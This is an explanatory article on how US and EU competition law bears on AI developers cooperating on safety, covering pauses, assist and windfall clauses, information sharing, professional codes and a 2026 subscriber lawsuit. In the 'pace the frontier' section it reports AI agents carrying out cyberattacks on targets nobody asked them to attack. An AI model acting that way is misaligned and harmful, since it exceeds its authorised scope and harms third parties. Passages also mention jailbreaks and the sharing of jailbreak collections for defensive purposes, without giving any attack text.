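# Antitrust law and cooperation among AI developers on safety

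## What does competition law forbid rival AI developers to agree?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, is the body of law against agreements, mergers and conduct that harm competition. It applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) as it does to airlines and cement makers. It raises an unusual difficulty for AI developers, because a company may not want to take some of the steps that might make the technology safer unless its rivals take them too.

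A developer that delays a model for three more months of testing bears the cost alone, and a rival that skips the tests may win its customers in the meantime. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies might be better off if they all took care, but each has a reason to cut corners.

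An obvious remedy is for the rivals to agree to run the same tests, tell one another about dangerous findings, or slow down together. But competition law polices agreements between competitors, which lawyers call horizontal agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) described real concern inside the leading AI companies that working together would lead regulators to act against them. In 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in development, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

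In January 2021, the Legal Priorities Project, a research group since renamed the Institute for Law and AI, put the problem on its research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*. Winter, Schuett and colleagues made AI one of the agenda's focus areas and asked whether antitrust law hinders or permits cooperation between developers on safety. Little was available to read on the subject at the time. The antitrust reading list on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has five works, all from 2020 and 2021. Brundage and colleagues discussed antitrust in an appendix to a report on how developers can make verifiable claims, and Fischer and colleagues treated it as one of the US government's means of influencing AI. The other three works focus on antitrust. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation under EU law. O'Keefe (2021),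 in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, asked whether a professional code could bar engineers from building unsafe AI. An earlier study by O'Keefe examined how national security has affected antitrust decisions.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, explains in its guide to the statutes. Read literally, the ban would outlaw even an ordinary business partnership, since the partners have in a sense agreed not to compete with each other. A court must therefore decide whether the companies agreed at all and, if they did, whether their agreement is of a kind that is unlawful whatever its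 merits. If it is not, the court must decide whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company that decides on its own to delay a model, even if its rivals all do the same. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and the leading case on it is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers sued the big regional telephone companies, alleging that they had conspired to stay out of one another's territories. The subscribers based this claim mostly on the fact that the companies had stayed out. The Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot proceed on parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. Plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that the companies agreed beforehand, and must do so before getting access to the companies' internal documents.

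Suppose two AI developers each withhold a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. If each had its own alarming test results and feared lawsuits, self-interest explains both decisions and there is no antitrust case. Now suppose the decisions came the day after a call between the two chief executives, and either company would have lost heavily by holding back alone. An agreement then begins to look like the better explanation. Plaintiffs sometimes meet this standard. In a suit against record companies over music sold online, the Second Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, found enough in the complaint to suggest an agreement and sent the case back to the trial court that had dismissed it.

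Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning they are unlawful by nature and a court will not consider any justification for them. The FTC's examples are plain arrangements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. Hua and Belfield add agreements to restrict output, and O'Keefe adds most boycotts, including joint refusals to make certain products. Treating joint refusals this way is a problem for AI safety because a shared promise not to build a dangerous model is, on its face, a joint refusal to make a product.

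Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the procedure in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. If the plaintiff does so, the defendant must show a procompetitive benefit, meaning a gain from improved competition, such as better information for buyers. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that substantially less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit.

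The plaintiff's first step, proving harm to competition, is difficult. American Express had contracts that stopped shops from nudging customers towards cheaper cards. The federal government and several states proved at trial that the contracts raised the fees shops paid, but they still lost. The Supreme Court held that shops and cardholders belong to a single market, so higher fees for shops did not by themselves prove harm to competition, particularly when the number of card transactions had gone up. Those contracts were vertical, between a supplier and its customers, and judges tend to be warier of agreements among rivals. Even so, the case shows how much a plaintiff must prove about a market before the defendant has to justify anything, and the market for advanced AI models would not be easy to define because its products change every few months.

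*NCAA v. Alston*, decided in 2021, shows how the later steps work. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, limited the education-related benefits that colleges could give their athletes, and argued that amateurism helped draw audiences. The Court accepted that a defendant need not use "anything like the least restrictive means" of reaching a legitimate goal (Alston & Bird, 2021). The NCAA still lost, because significantly less restrictive rules could have secured whatever benefits it sought (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*).

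Most rule-of-reason cases end before the court weighs harm against benefit, usually because the plaintiff has not proved the harm. A group of AI developers would therefore have a decent chance of winning under the rule of reason, but they would have almost none under the per se rule. The most important dispute is likely to be over which rule applies.

### Article 101

The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which also binds American and Chinese developers if they have customers or activities in the EU. Paragraph 1 prohibits agreements between "undertakings" that may affect trade between member states and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". An undertaking is anyone engaged in economic activity, which, as Hua and Belfield point out, can include a non-profit organisation. Becoming a charity does not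 exempt a developer from the rule, nor does running a safety scheme through an industry association.

The term "agreement" is broad and includes gentlemen's agreements and agreements that the parties never carry out. Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies make no binding deal but knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation.

Restrictions of competition can be "by object" or "by effect". A restriction by object is so plainly harmful that the authority need not prove any effect on the market. Examples are price-fixing, limits on output or sales, paying a competitor to delay a product launch, and exchanging information that makes rivals' behaviour more predictable. The last example is relevant when developers talk about sharing their plans. If an agreement's object is not clearly anticompetitive, the authority must examine its effect on the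 market, and the agreement breaches the article only if that effect is to restrict competition.

A breach of paragraph 1 does not end the matter, because paragraph 3 exempts an agreement that meets all of four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress. The parties have to substantiate the gain, including its likely size and how the agreement brings it about.
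2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit, enough to make up for any higher prices or lower output.
3. Each restriction in the agreement is indispensable. If the companies could realistically have achieved the same thing alone, or by a milder arrangement, the exemption fails.
4. The agreement does not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

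The last condition is hardest to meet when an agreement includes every leading developer. Unfortunately, safety commitments tend to need all of them, since a single company outside the agreement could undermine it.

Hua and Belfield compare paragraph 3 to the rule of reason. The two are similar, but they differ in two ways that matter to developers. In the United States, the plaintiff must prove harm before the defendant has to justify anything, while in Europe the companies must prove that they meet all four conditions. But the European exemption is open in theory even to a restriction by object, though the argument is hard to win, whereas American law does not let companies justify an agreement that is per se illegal.

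### Benefits to society at large

The two systems also differ on which benefits count, and this difference is central to AI safety. American courts accept only benefits to competition. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court called a restraint defended on such grounds "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. O'Keefe quotes this passage because the engineers' argument so closely resembles the case against racing to build AI. The Court took the same position in *Alston*. Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Reaffirms that Social Benefits Cannot Trump Competition* describes how the NCAA appealed to the value of higher education and the Court refused to let social objectives beyond competition excuse the restraint.

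O'Keefe concludes that, for AI, the benefit must reach the product's consumers, and that reduced risk to the general public does not qualify. A joint standard that stops models from leaking their customers' secrets improves the product for the people who pay for it. But a standard that stops models from helping someone make a bioweapon mostly protects people who are not customers, so a defendant would have to show the court some other benefit that buyers receive.

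European law leaves more room, because "technical or economic progress" is a wider phrase than procompetitive benefit. Hua and Belfield read paragraph 3 as allowing a court to weigh ethical or safety improvements against higher prices. They also note that concerns about sustainability increasingly challenge the law's focus on consumers rather than society as a whole. But consumers must still receive a fair share of the benefits, so the public interest is not a complete defence in Europe either. *Wouters*, a case on the rules of the Dutch bar, shows another way for an agreement to be lawful. The European Court of Justice placed a professional rule outside paragraph 1 altogether because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. That rule had a public-law character, which a private pact among AI companies would lack unless a government backed it.

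### Who can sue, and for how much

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC share enforcement, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A company convicted under Section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine can rise to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost, if either of those amounts is over $100 million. According to the FTC, prosecutors typically keep criminal cases for intentional and clear violations such as price-fixing. An openly announced safety agreement would be an unusual target for prosecution.

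Civil suits are the more realistic danger. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and businesses and individuals can sue for themselves. According to the FTC, businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a successful private plaintiff recovers three times the loss, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. State attorneys general also recover triple damages.

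Suppose an AI company has one million subscribers, and an unlawful agreement with a rival costs each of them $2 a month, perhaps because neither company still feels pressure to cut its price. Over a year the subscribers lose $2 × 1,000,000 × 12, or $24 million, which the court trebles to $72 million. With fifty million subscribers, the award would be $3.6 billion, far above the ordinary criminal maximum. Subscribers could win this award without any government agency taking action.

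The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and private claims can follow there too. Hua and Belfield cite a British action against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers, which sought £14 billion on the basis of a Commission decision that had imposed no fine. Mastercard fought the case for years before it settled for £200 million, so the sum claimed is a poor guide to what defendants pay.

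Hua and Belfield think that legal uncertainty alone could dissuade companies from some kinds of cooperation. A company's lawyers could advise against signing a safety agreement because they think a lawsuit over it could survive the first motion to dismiss, even if they don't believe the agreement is unlawful.

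## Which forms of safety cooperation are likely to be lawful?

Most forms of safety cooperation could be lawful in the EU if companies designed them carefully. Hua and Belfield concluded this after testing fourteen proposals against Article 101, the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. Two of the proposals are promises about a future in which AI has changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies could adopt the other twelve now, for instance by auditing one another or agreeing on safety tests. Proposals are most likely to break the law if they lead a company to stop developing a product or delay its release.

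Hua and Belfield were predicting how the European Commission and the courts would decide, and they had to reason from cases about car glass, bananas and container shipping. They covered only EU law, and within it only Article 101, so a scheme that passes their test could still breach merger control rules or the rules on dominant companies. They also relied on guidelines from 2011, which the Commission has since replaced with its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations*, the main changes include a new chapter on sustainability agreements and a substantially revised chapter on information exchange. The information exchange chapter matters most for AI developers, and its revision makes some of the fourteen proposals look safer and others riskier.

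| Form of cooperation | Competition concern | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assist clause: stop competing with a leading project and help it | Rivals agree not to compete | Decide alone; do not urge rivals to follow; help in ways that do not reduce output or innovation |
| Windfall clause: give away part of any enormous profits | Companies hold back sales to stay below the threshold | Sign separately; keep the disincentive small |
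| Secure enclaves: agree on protected hardware and software for running AI | A shared standard shuts out competitors | Open the process and the standard to all on fair terms |
| Mutual monitoring: audit one another's development | Auditors learn a rival's secrets | Use a third party; share only what the audit needs |
| Red-teaming: attack one another's systems to find weaknesses | Companies reveal how their technology works | Limit what staff disclose and who sees it |
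| Incident sharing: report what went wrong in safety testing | Reports give insight into a rival's research | Publish the reports, or have a third party combine or anonymise them |
| Compute accounting: report the computing power used in big projects | Figures reveal a major cost and hint at strategy | Have a third party combine and anonymise the figures |
| "Heads-up": warn rivals before publication or release | Rivals learn future plans and may agree on a delay | Give rivals no power to delay; use a third-party reviewer |
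| Seconding staff to a rival | Staff carry research plans between companies | Confine secondees to safety work, under contract |
| Third-party auditing | The auditor passes secrets between rivals | Keep the auditor independent and discreet |
| Bias and safety bounties: reward people who report flaws | A rival claiming a bounty reveals its own methods | Disclose only what the report needs |
| Standardised benchmarks: agree on common safety tests | Some companies cannot help set or use the standard | Give access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
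| Standardised audit trails: keep common logs of how systems work | As for benchmarks | As for benchmarks |
| Publication and release norms | Strict norms stop companies releasing products | Keep the norms voluntary; avoid outright bans |

### The assist clause

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for assistance would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in development that left no time for safety precautions.

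A promise that one company makes by itself is not an agreement, so Article 101 does not apply to it. But Article 101 could apply if rivals adopt matching clauses. Hua and Belfield point out that the Commission can treat a series of public announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding. In 2016 it took that preliminary view of shipping lines that had publicly announced price rises without any direct agreement. If the Commission found such an understanding among AI companies, they would be in breach from the moment they reached it, even if no project ever came close enough to trigger the clause.

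A lawyer reviewing an assist clause has more reason to object now than in 2021. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission warns companies against announcing strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. If a company publicly tells competitors how it will react to their conduct, and the statement does not clearly benefit customers, the Commission will consider it a restriction by object, which requires no proof of actual harm. An assist clause is a public statement of how a company will react if a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI could reply that customers benefit from safer technology, and the Commission would still need to show some coordination with rivals.

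Carrying out the promise is a separate legal problem. The company could merge with the leader, form a joint venture with it or pool their research. Or it could slow down, move its researchers to other work or put them on leave. Slowing down is lawful if the company acts alone, but a conversation with the leader about timing could turn it into an unlawful arrangement. The Commission could also treat the promise and everything that followed as one continuous infringement. This usually means a larger fine and can make each participant liable for what the others did.

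Competition to build the most advanced AI would suffer most if the assisting company was close to success itself and few strong competitors remained. EU rules automatically exempt some joint research, but under the version that Hua and Belfield examined, the companies could not together have more than 25% of the existing markets that the new technology would improve or replace. A leading developer and its helper might well exceed that share.

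Without the automatic exemption, the companies would have to meet the four conditions in Article 101(3). They would have to prove that their cooperation makes AI safer. This is difficult because competition authorities generally think racing leads to better products, so the companies would need evidence that it makes AI more dangerous. Hua and Belfield suggest arguing from the cost savings of pooled research, which are easier to measure. The users of the eventual product would also have to gain more from its safety than they lost through higher prices or less choice. The cooperation would have to be indispensable, so it would not qualify if audits could achieve the same safety.

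Hua and Belfield call the last condition, that competition must survive, a catch-22 because the presence of rivals helps make the cooperation lawful but also keeps the race going.

They advise leaving some viable competitors outside the arrangement, beginning cooperation early, and moving the assisting company's researchers into safety work instead of dismissing them. Cooperating early does not fit OpenAI's clause well, because the clause takes effect only when a project is close to success, and by then the assisting company may be close too. The safest course is for each company to decide alone, both when it makes the promise and when it carries it out, and never to lobby its rivals to do the same.

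### Sharing windfall profits

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, for example if they pass $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in 2020 as a way to spread wealth that advanced AI might otherwise concentrate in a few companies.

A company could make this promise to a trust that collects and distributes the money. If the trust sells nothing, Article 101 does not apply to the contract. But a company might refuse to sign unless its rivals sign too, and if the rivals promise one another to sign, Article 101 could apply to that agreement.

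Giving money away does not in itself restrict competition, but a company near the threshold might sell less to stay below it. The strength of that incentive depends on how the levy is designed. Suppose the levy is 10% and applies to all of a company's profit once it passes $1 trillion. A company that made $1.01 trillion would pay $101 billion and keep $909 billion, so it would have done better to stop at $999 billion. If the levy applies only to profit above $1 trillion, the same company pays $1 billion and keeps $1.009 trillion, and earning more always leaves it better off.

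Supporters of the clause seem to prefer a levy on the excess alone. Companies would still have some reasons to stay below the threshold, since passing it might attract regulators and drive investors towards companies without a clause. But the Commission would have to prove that the companies were likely to compete less, and the EU courts ask for solid evidence of such effects. In *European Night Services* (1998), the General Court rejected the Commission's theory about a joint venture as an unsupported hypothesis. Hua and Belfield therefore rate the risk as low.

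If the Commission proved harm, the companies would probably struggle to win an exemption. A gift to humanity does not obviously improve a product or advance technology, and most of the people it helps are not the product's users. The companies would also find it hard to show that a mutual promise was indispensable, since each could have signed alone. Only the condition that the agreement not eliminate competition looks easy to meet, because the companies would still be competing.

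Hua and Belfield mainly suggest dropping the mutual promise, although they leave open whether companies would sign without it. A company's articles of association could also require it to honour the clause in good faith, so that directors who evaded the threshold would breach their duties.

### Exchanging safety information

Developers already exchange some safety information, and whether this is lawful depends mostly on what they tell each other. Competition law covers information exchange because companies that know their rivals' plans can stop competing without making a deal. A cartel can also use the information to catch members who break its agreement.

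Suppose developer A discovers that a certain phrasing makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and the same phrasing works on developer B's model. A tells B, and B fixes the problem. B has learned nothing about A's prices or plans, and the two companies compete as hard as before.

Suppose A tells B that it will release its next model in October and has reserved the chips to train a bigger one in the spring. B had planned to launch in June for fear that A would launch first, but now it can wait until September. B might spend the extra months on safety testing, as people who worry about an AI race would want. But competition law exists to preserve that fear of being overtaken, and B's customers would wait three months longer for the product.

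The European Commission makes a similar distinction in its 2023 guidelines. It regards non-confidential technical matters, such as standards or health and safety, as generally not commercially sensitive. But it also lists types of information whose exchange has counted as a restriction by object in past cases, including future production capacity, commercial strategy and product features that matter to consumers. Training plans are not on the list, but sharing them could reveal all three of these types of information.

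A newly found vulnerability is hard to classify as harmless technical information because it is confidential until somebody fixes it. The better argument for sharing it is that a rival learns very little from it about the company's strategy. That argument is weaker if the report also explains how the model works or when the company will release the next one.

A company can break the law just by receiving sensitive information from a competitor, because the Commission presumes that the company uses it unless it openly objects or reports the matter to the authorities. Even one conversation can be enough. A meeting held with good intentions can also break the law. In one example in the guidelines, competitors meet to discuss environmental rules, start revealing their development plans and end up agreeing not to make products greener than the law requires. AI developers who met to discuss safety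 could likewise agree to do no more than the legal minimum.

Hua and Belfield advise companies to share information that is public, old or combined with other companies' data. But safety information tends to be most useful when it is recent, secret and about one model, so developers may need an exemption. Safety counts as a benefit, and in 1994 the Commission exempted a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would make driving safer. Users would receive much of the benefit because they would get a safer model, and competition would survive if some rivals stayed outside the arrangement. Indispensability would be difficult to show, because an independent body could often collect the information and pass on only the lessons.

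That body must be more than a go-between. The EU courts held a Swiss consultancy liable for helping to run a chemicals cartel, although it sold no chemicals. Where a company needs a competitor's information, the Commission recommends a "clean team", a small group of employees who take no part in commercial decisions and are bound by strict confidentiality rules. It also suggests that companies check the agenda before a meeting, bring a competition lawyer and walk out if the others start to discuss their plans.

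HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains that the rewritten chapter follows recent judgments and gives more guidance on restrictions by object. Part of this guidance could help AI developers. If they can show that an exchange has benefits for competition significant enough to raise reasonable doubt that it is harmful by nature, the Commission must examine its actual effects.

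### Warnings before release, and joint standards

Warning a rival about a forthcoming model is legally riskier than sharing a vulnerability. OpenAI's researchers recommended better communication between developers after the release of GPT-2, an early language model, because they had not known how soon other companies would publish similar systems. A warning could let rivals point out dangers before the model is released. But it also reveals future plans and gives the companies an opportunity to agree on a delay, which could be a restriction by object. Exchanging plans may be unlawful even if the companies do not agree and none of them delays a release. Hua and Belfield propose sending the material to an outside reviewer, who would judge it by criteria set in advance.

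Joint safety standards are much easier to defend, since competition law usually treats standards as good for competition. A standard generally falls outside Article 101 if companies are free to depart from it, all affected competitors can take part in a transparent process for setting it, and anyone can use it on fair terms. Hua and Belfield applied this test to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many large technology companies. Its standards were voluntary and public, but it had no formal vote and did not make clear how it used consultation responses. Hua and Belfield advised it to publish its procedure. According to Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023*, the 2023 guidelines are more flexible about open participation, which could help a small group of experts write a standard.

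A standard that forbids companies to release a dangerous model or publish dangerous research, however, may limit output by object. Companies would have to show that milder measures, such as removing the most dangerous details or sharing the research only with trusted readers, would not work, and that the safety benefit outweighs the loss of competition. Hua and Belfield think proving the benefit would be harder than for a standard on car emissions or the battery life of fire alarms, where the benefits are easier to test and measure.

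### The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023, runs an arrangement that resembles the incident sharing that Hua and Belfield describe. All of its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent the previous year working out what to share and what legal protections they needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies that have tested it are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

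The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and used them to improve their models' safety. Prices, release dates and training schedules are not among the kinds of information it lists.

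The agreement also restricts how a company may use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as training the company's model to fix a known safety gap. These limits closely match Hua and Belfield's advice to share no more than necessary and to control by contract how rivals use it. The Forum says it has built a "legal and technical architecture" to ensure antitrust compliance but does not explain how this works, so an outsider cannot tell whether the people who receive the information are separate from those who plan products.

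Reports about dangerous capabilities probably need the most care. If a company tells its rivals that an unreleased model is good at breaking into computer networks, they learn about a hazard, but also how advanced the model is. The company could reduce the antitrust risk by describing the hazard without identifying the model or saying when it will come out.

The European Commission warns that an information exchange covering much of a market can put the companies outside it at a disadvantage, and recommends objective and non-discriminatory rules for joining. For example, a small developer that never heard about a serious vulnerability might sell a less safe product than its larger competitors. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. Article 101 would still apply if public authorities merely encouraged companies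 to share information. In May 2026, more than a year after its members signed, the Forum still warned that legal ambiguity about what companies can share could undermine information sharing.

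## Could rival developers lawfully agree to slow down or not to build unsafe AI?

Rivals that agree to slow down give up some of the competition that antitrust law protects. In court, they would most want to argue that AI is dangerous and that racing to build it increases the danger. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider an argument of this kind.

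The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, and the US government sued. The society argued that price competition would produce deceptively low bids and lead engineers to do inferior work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without finding that the engineers were wrong about the danger. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that judges could not reopen the question for one industry. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

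Better evidence that racing is dangerous would not help AI developers overcome this ruling, because the Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes has bad consequences. It reasoned the same way in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), where dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. The Court rejected their defence that the agreement protected the quality of care.

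But the 1978 ruling left a little room for professional codes. The Court said that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition and that a code may properly deal with deception, but that a ban on all competitive bidding was far too broad a way to prevent it. A profession may therefore have a better chance of defending a rule that protects clients from being misled than one that protects the public from competition.

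### A professional code against unsafe AI

O'Keefe tried to use that opening for AI safety. He imagined AI engineers agreeing not to build unsafe AI and putting that promise in the ethical code of a professional body like the American Medical Association (AMA). Courts usually treat joint refusals of this kind as per se illegal, but O'Keefe argued that a court might instead apply the rule of reason. His argument has three premises.

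1. *The rule comes from a professional body.* In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers and refused to exempt the professions from antitrust law. In a footnote, however, it said that the public service aspect of a profession might sometimes call for different treatment. The Court has described engineering as a learned profession, and O'Keefe sees no reason to leave out computer engineers.

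2. *The rule does not directly affect price or the level of output.* The lawyers' fee schedule and the engineers' bidding ban both failed this test. O'Keefe says that a code against unsafe AI would pass because it prohibits a defective product without fixing how much of anything else the industry makes.

3. *The rule corrects a market failure.* In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a dentists' code restricted advertisements that promised low prices. The Court required a full rule-of-reason review, partly because patients know much less than dentists and struggle to judge the quality of their work. O'Keefe argues that AI engineers likewise know far better than their clients whether a system is safe.

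The second premise is the easiest to attack. O'Keefe reads "level of output" as a level above zero, because refusing to make a product at all does not fix its price to the producers' benefit. But if a code keeps a new model off the market, the older models it would have replaced face less competition, and their makers may profit.

O'Keefe finds some support in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), where the Supreme Court observed that every product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. Most lower courts had nevertheless applied the rule of reason to standards. The Court explained that a safety standard can help competition if it rests on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents bias by members who would gain from stifling competition. These remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts. The case itself involved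 a maker of steel conduit that had abused standard-setting by helping to pack a meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

The third premise limits what the code could be for. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to summarise patient records and cannot tell that it sometimes invents allergies, though the engineers know it does. A rule against building such a system corrects a market failure, because the buyer lacks information that the engineers have. Now suppose a criminal buys a model because it is good at breaking into other people's computers. He knows what he is getting, and the people harmed have no part in the sale. O'Keefe says expressly that this risk to the public is not the market failure that counts.

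Some dangers affect both customers and strangers. An AI agent that attacks computers without being asked threatens strangers, but it is also a defective product for the customer held responsible for the attack. A code of conduct aimed at such faults would fit O'Keefe's argument better than one aimed at misuse. Even then, a plaintiff could argue that engineers should disclose the fault and let buyers choose, and a ban is hard to justify if disclosure would solve the problem.

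O'Keefe considers *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983) the closest precedent for the code. The AMA's ethical code told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone who practised unscientific medicine, and the AMA applied it to chiropractors, who sued. A federal appeals court held that the doctors' stated concern for patients raised questions delicate and novel enough "to escape per se treatment". The AMA later lost under the rule of reason, so AI engineers could still lose even if they obtained the kind of review O'Keefe wants.

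O'Keefe also points out that ethical rules already restrain engineers' work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board has advised that a computer engineer could not ethically write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to an engineering code other than the 1978 case, and he takes this as a sign that a safety code for AI would be fairly secure. This is weak evidence, because few people lose much money when an engineer refuses to falsify a pollution reading. A code that blocked a leading AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars and give it a strong reason to sue.

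O'Keefe claims only that there is an arguable case for rule-of-reason review, not that the code would survive that review or be legal. He also leaves "unsafe AI" undefined because experts disagree so much about what it means. Anyone drafting a real code would have to define the term, and the more experts disagree, the harder it would be to show a court that the rule rested on objective expert judgment.

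### The call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026 the question moved from working papers to a courtroom. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

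- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Leading developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

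His rivals answered the same day. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also expressed agreement.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, acknowledged that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

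### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. The press reports from September describe no ruling on whether the case may proceed.

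The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan notes that they also cite the request for a waiver as evidence. They say Amodei asked for one because he understood that he was proposing coordination, and that the companies then went ahead without it.

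The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for their money if the models improve more slowly. They do not say that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to the companies taking a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint.

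The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to slow down. Musk's three words included no date, limit or promise. Altman promised only to admit evaluators, which does not in itself delay any product. Amodei had presented coordination as a future step that needed government help, which suggests that he was not already offering a deal. Each company could also say that it had its own reasons for caution after the cyberattacks, so any similar behaviour was merely parallel conduct.

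Lehane's remark is more awkward for the defence because it shows that three of the companies were in contact before the essay appeared, although they may have been discussing tests or security rather than the pace of development. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. If competition made it too risky for any company to slow down alone, a court might infer that those that slowed down had received assurances from the others.

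Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they will have trouble proving damages. They sued six days after the essay appeared, too soon for subscribers to have missed many improvements. To calculate damages, they would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, and when. An injunction is a more realistic aim, since it can prevent a threatened loss.

The companies would also argue that the court should apply the rule of reason. Outside evaluators could give buyers information about a model that buyers cannot get themselves, and the Supreme Court recognised this kind of benefit in *California Dental*. But if the companies argued that slower progress was good because it made the public safer, they would be repeating the engineers' losing argument.

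### Three promises compared

Whether an agreement is lawful depends largely on what the companies promise. If each developer decides alone to pause, that is lawful parallel conduct, but a court may not believe that they acted alone. Its view will depend partly on each company's incentives.

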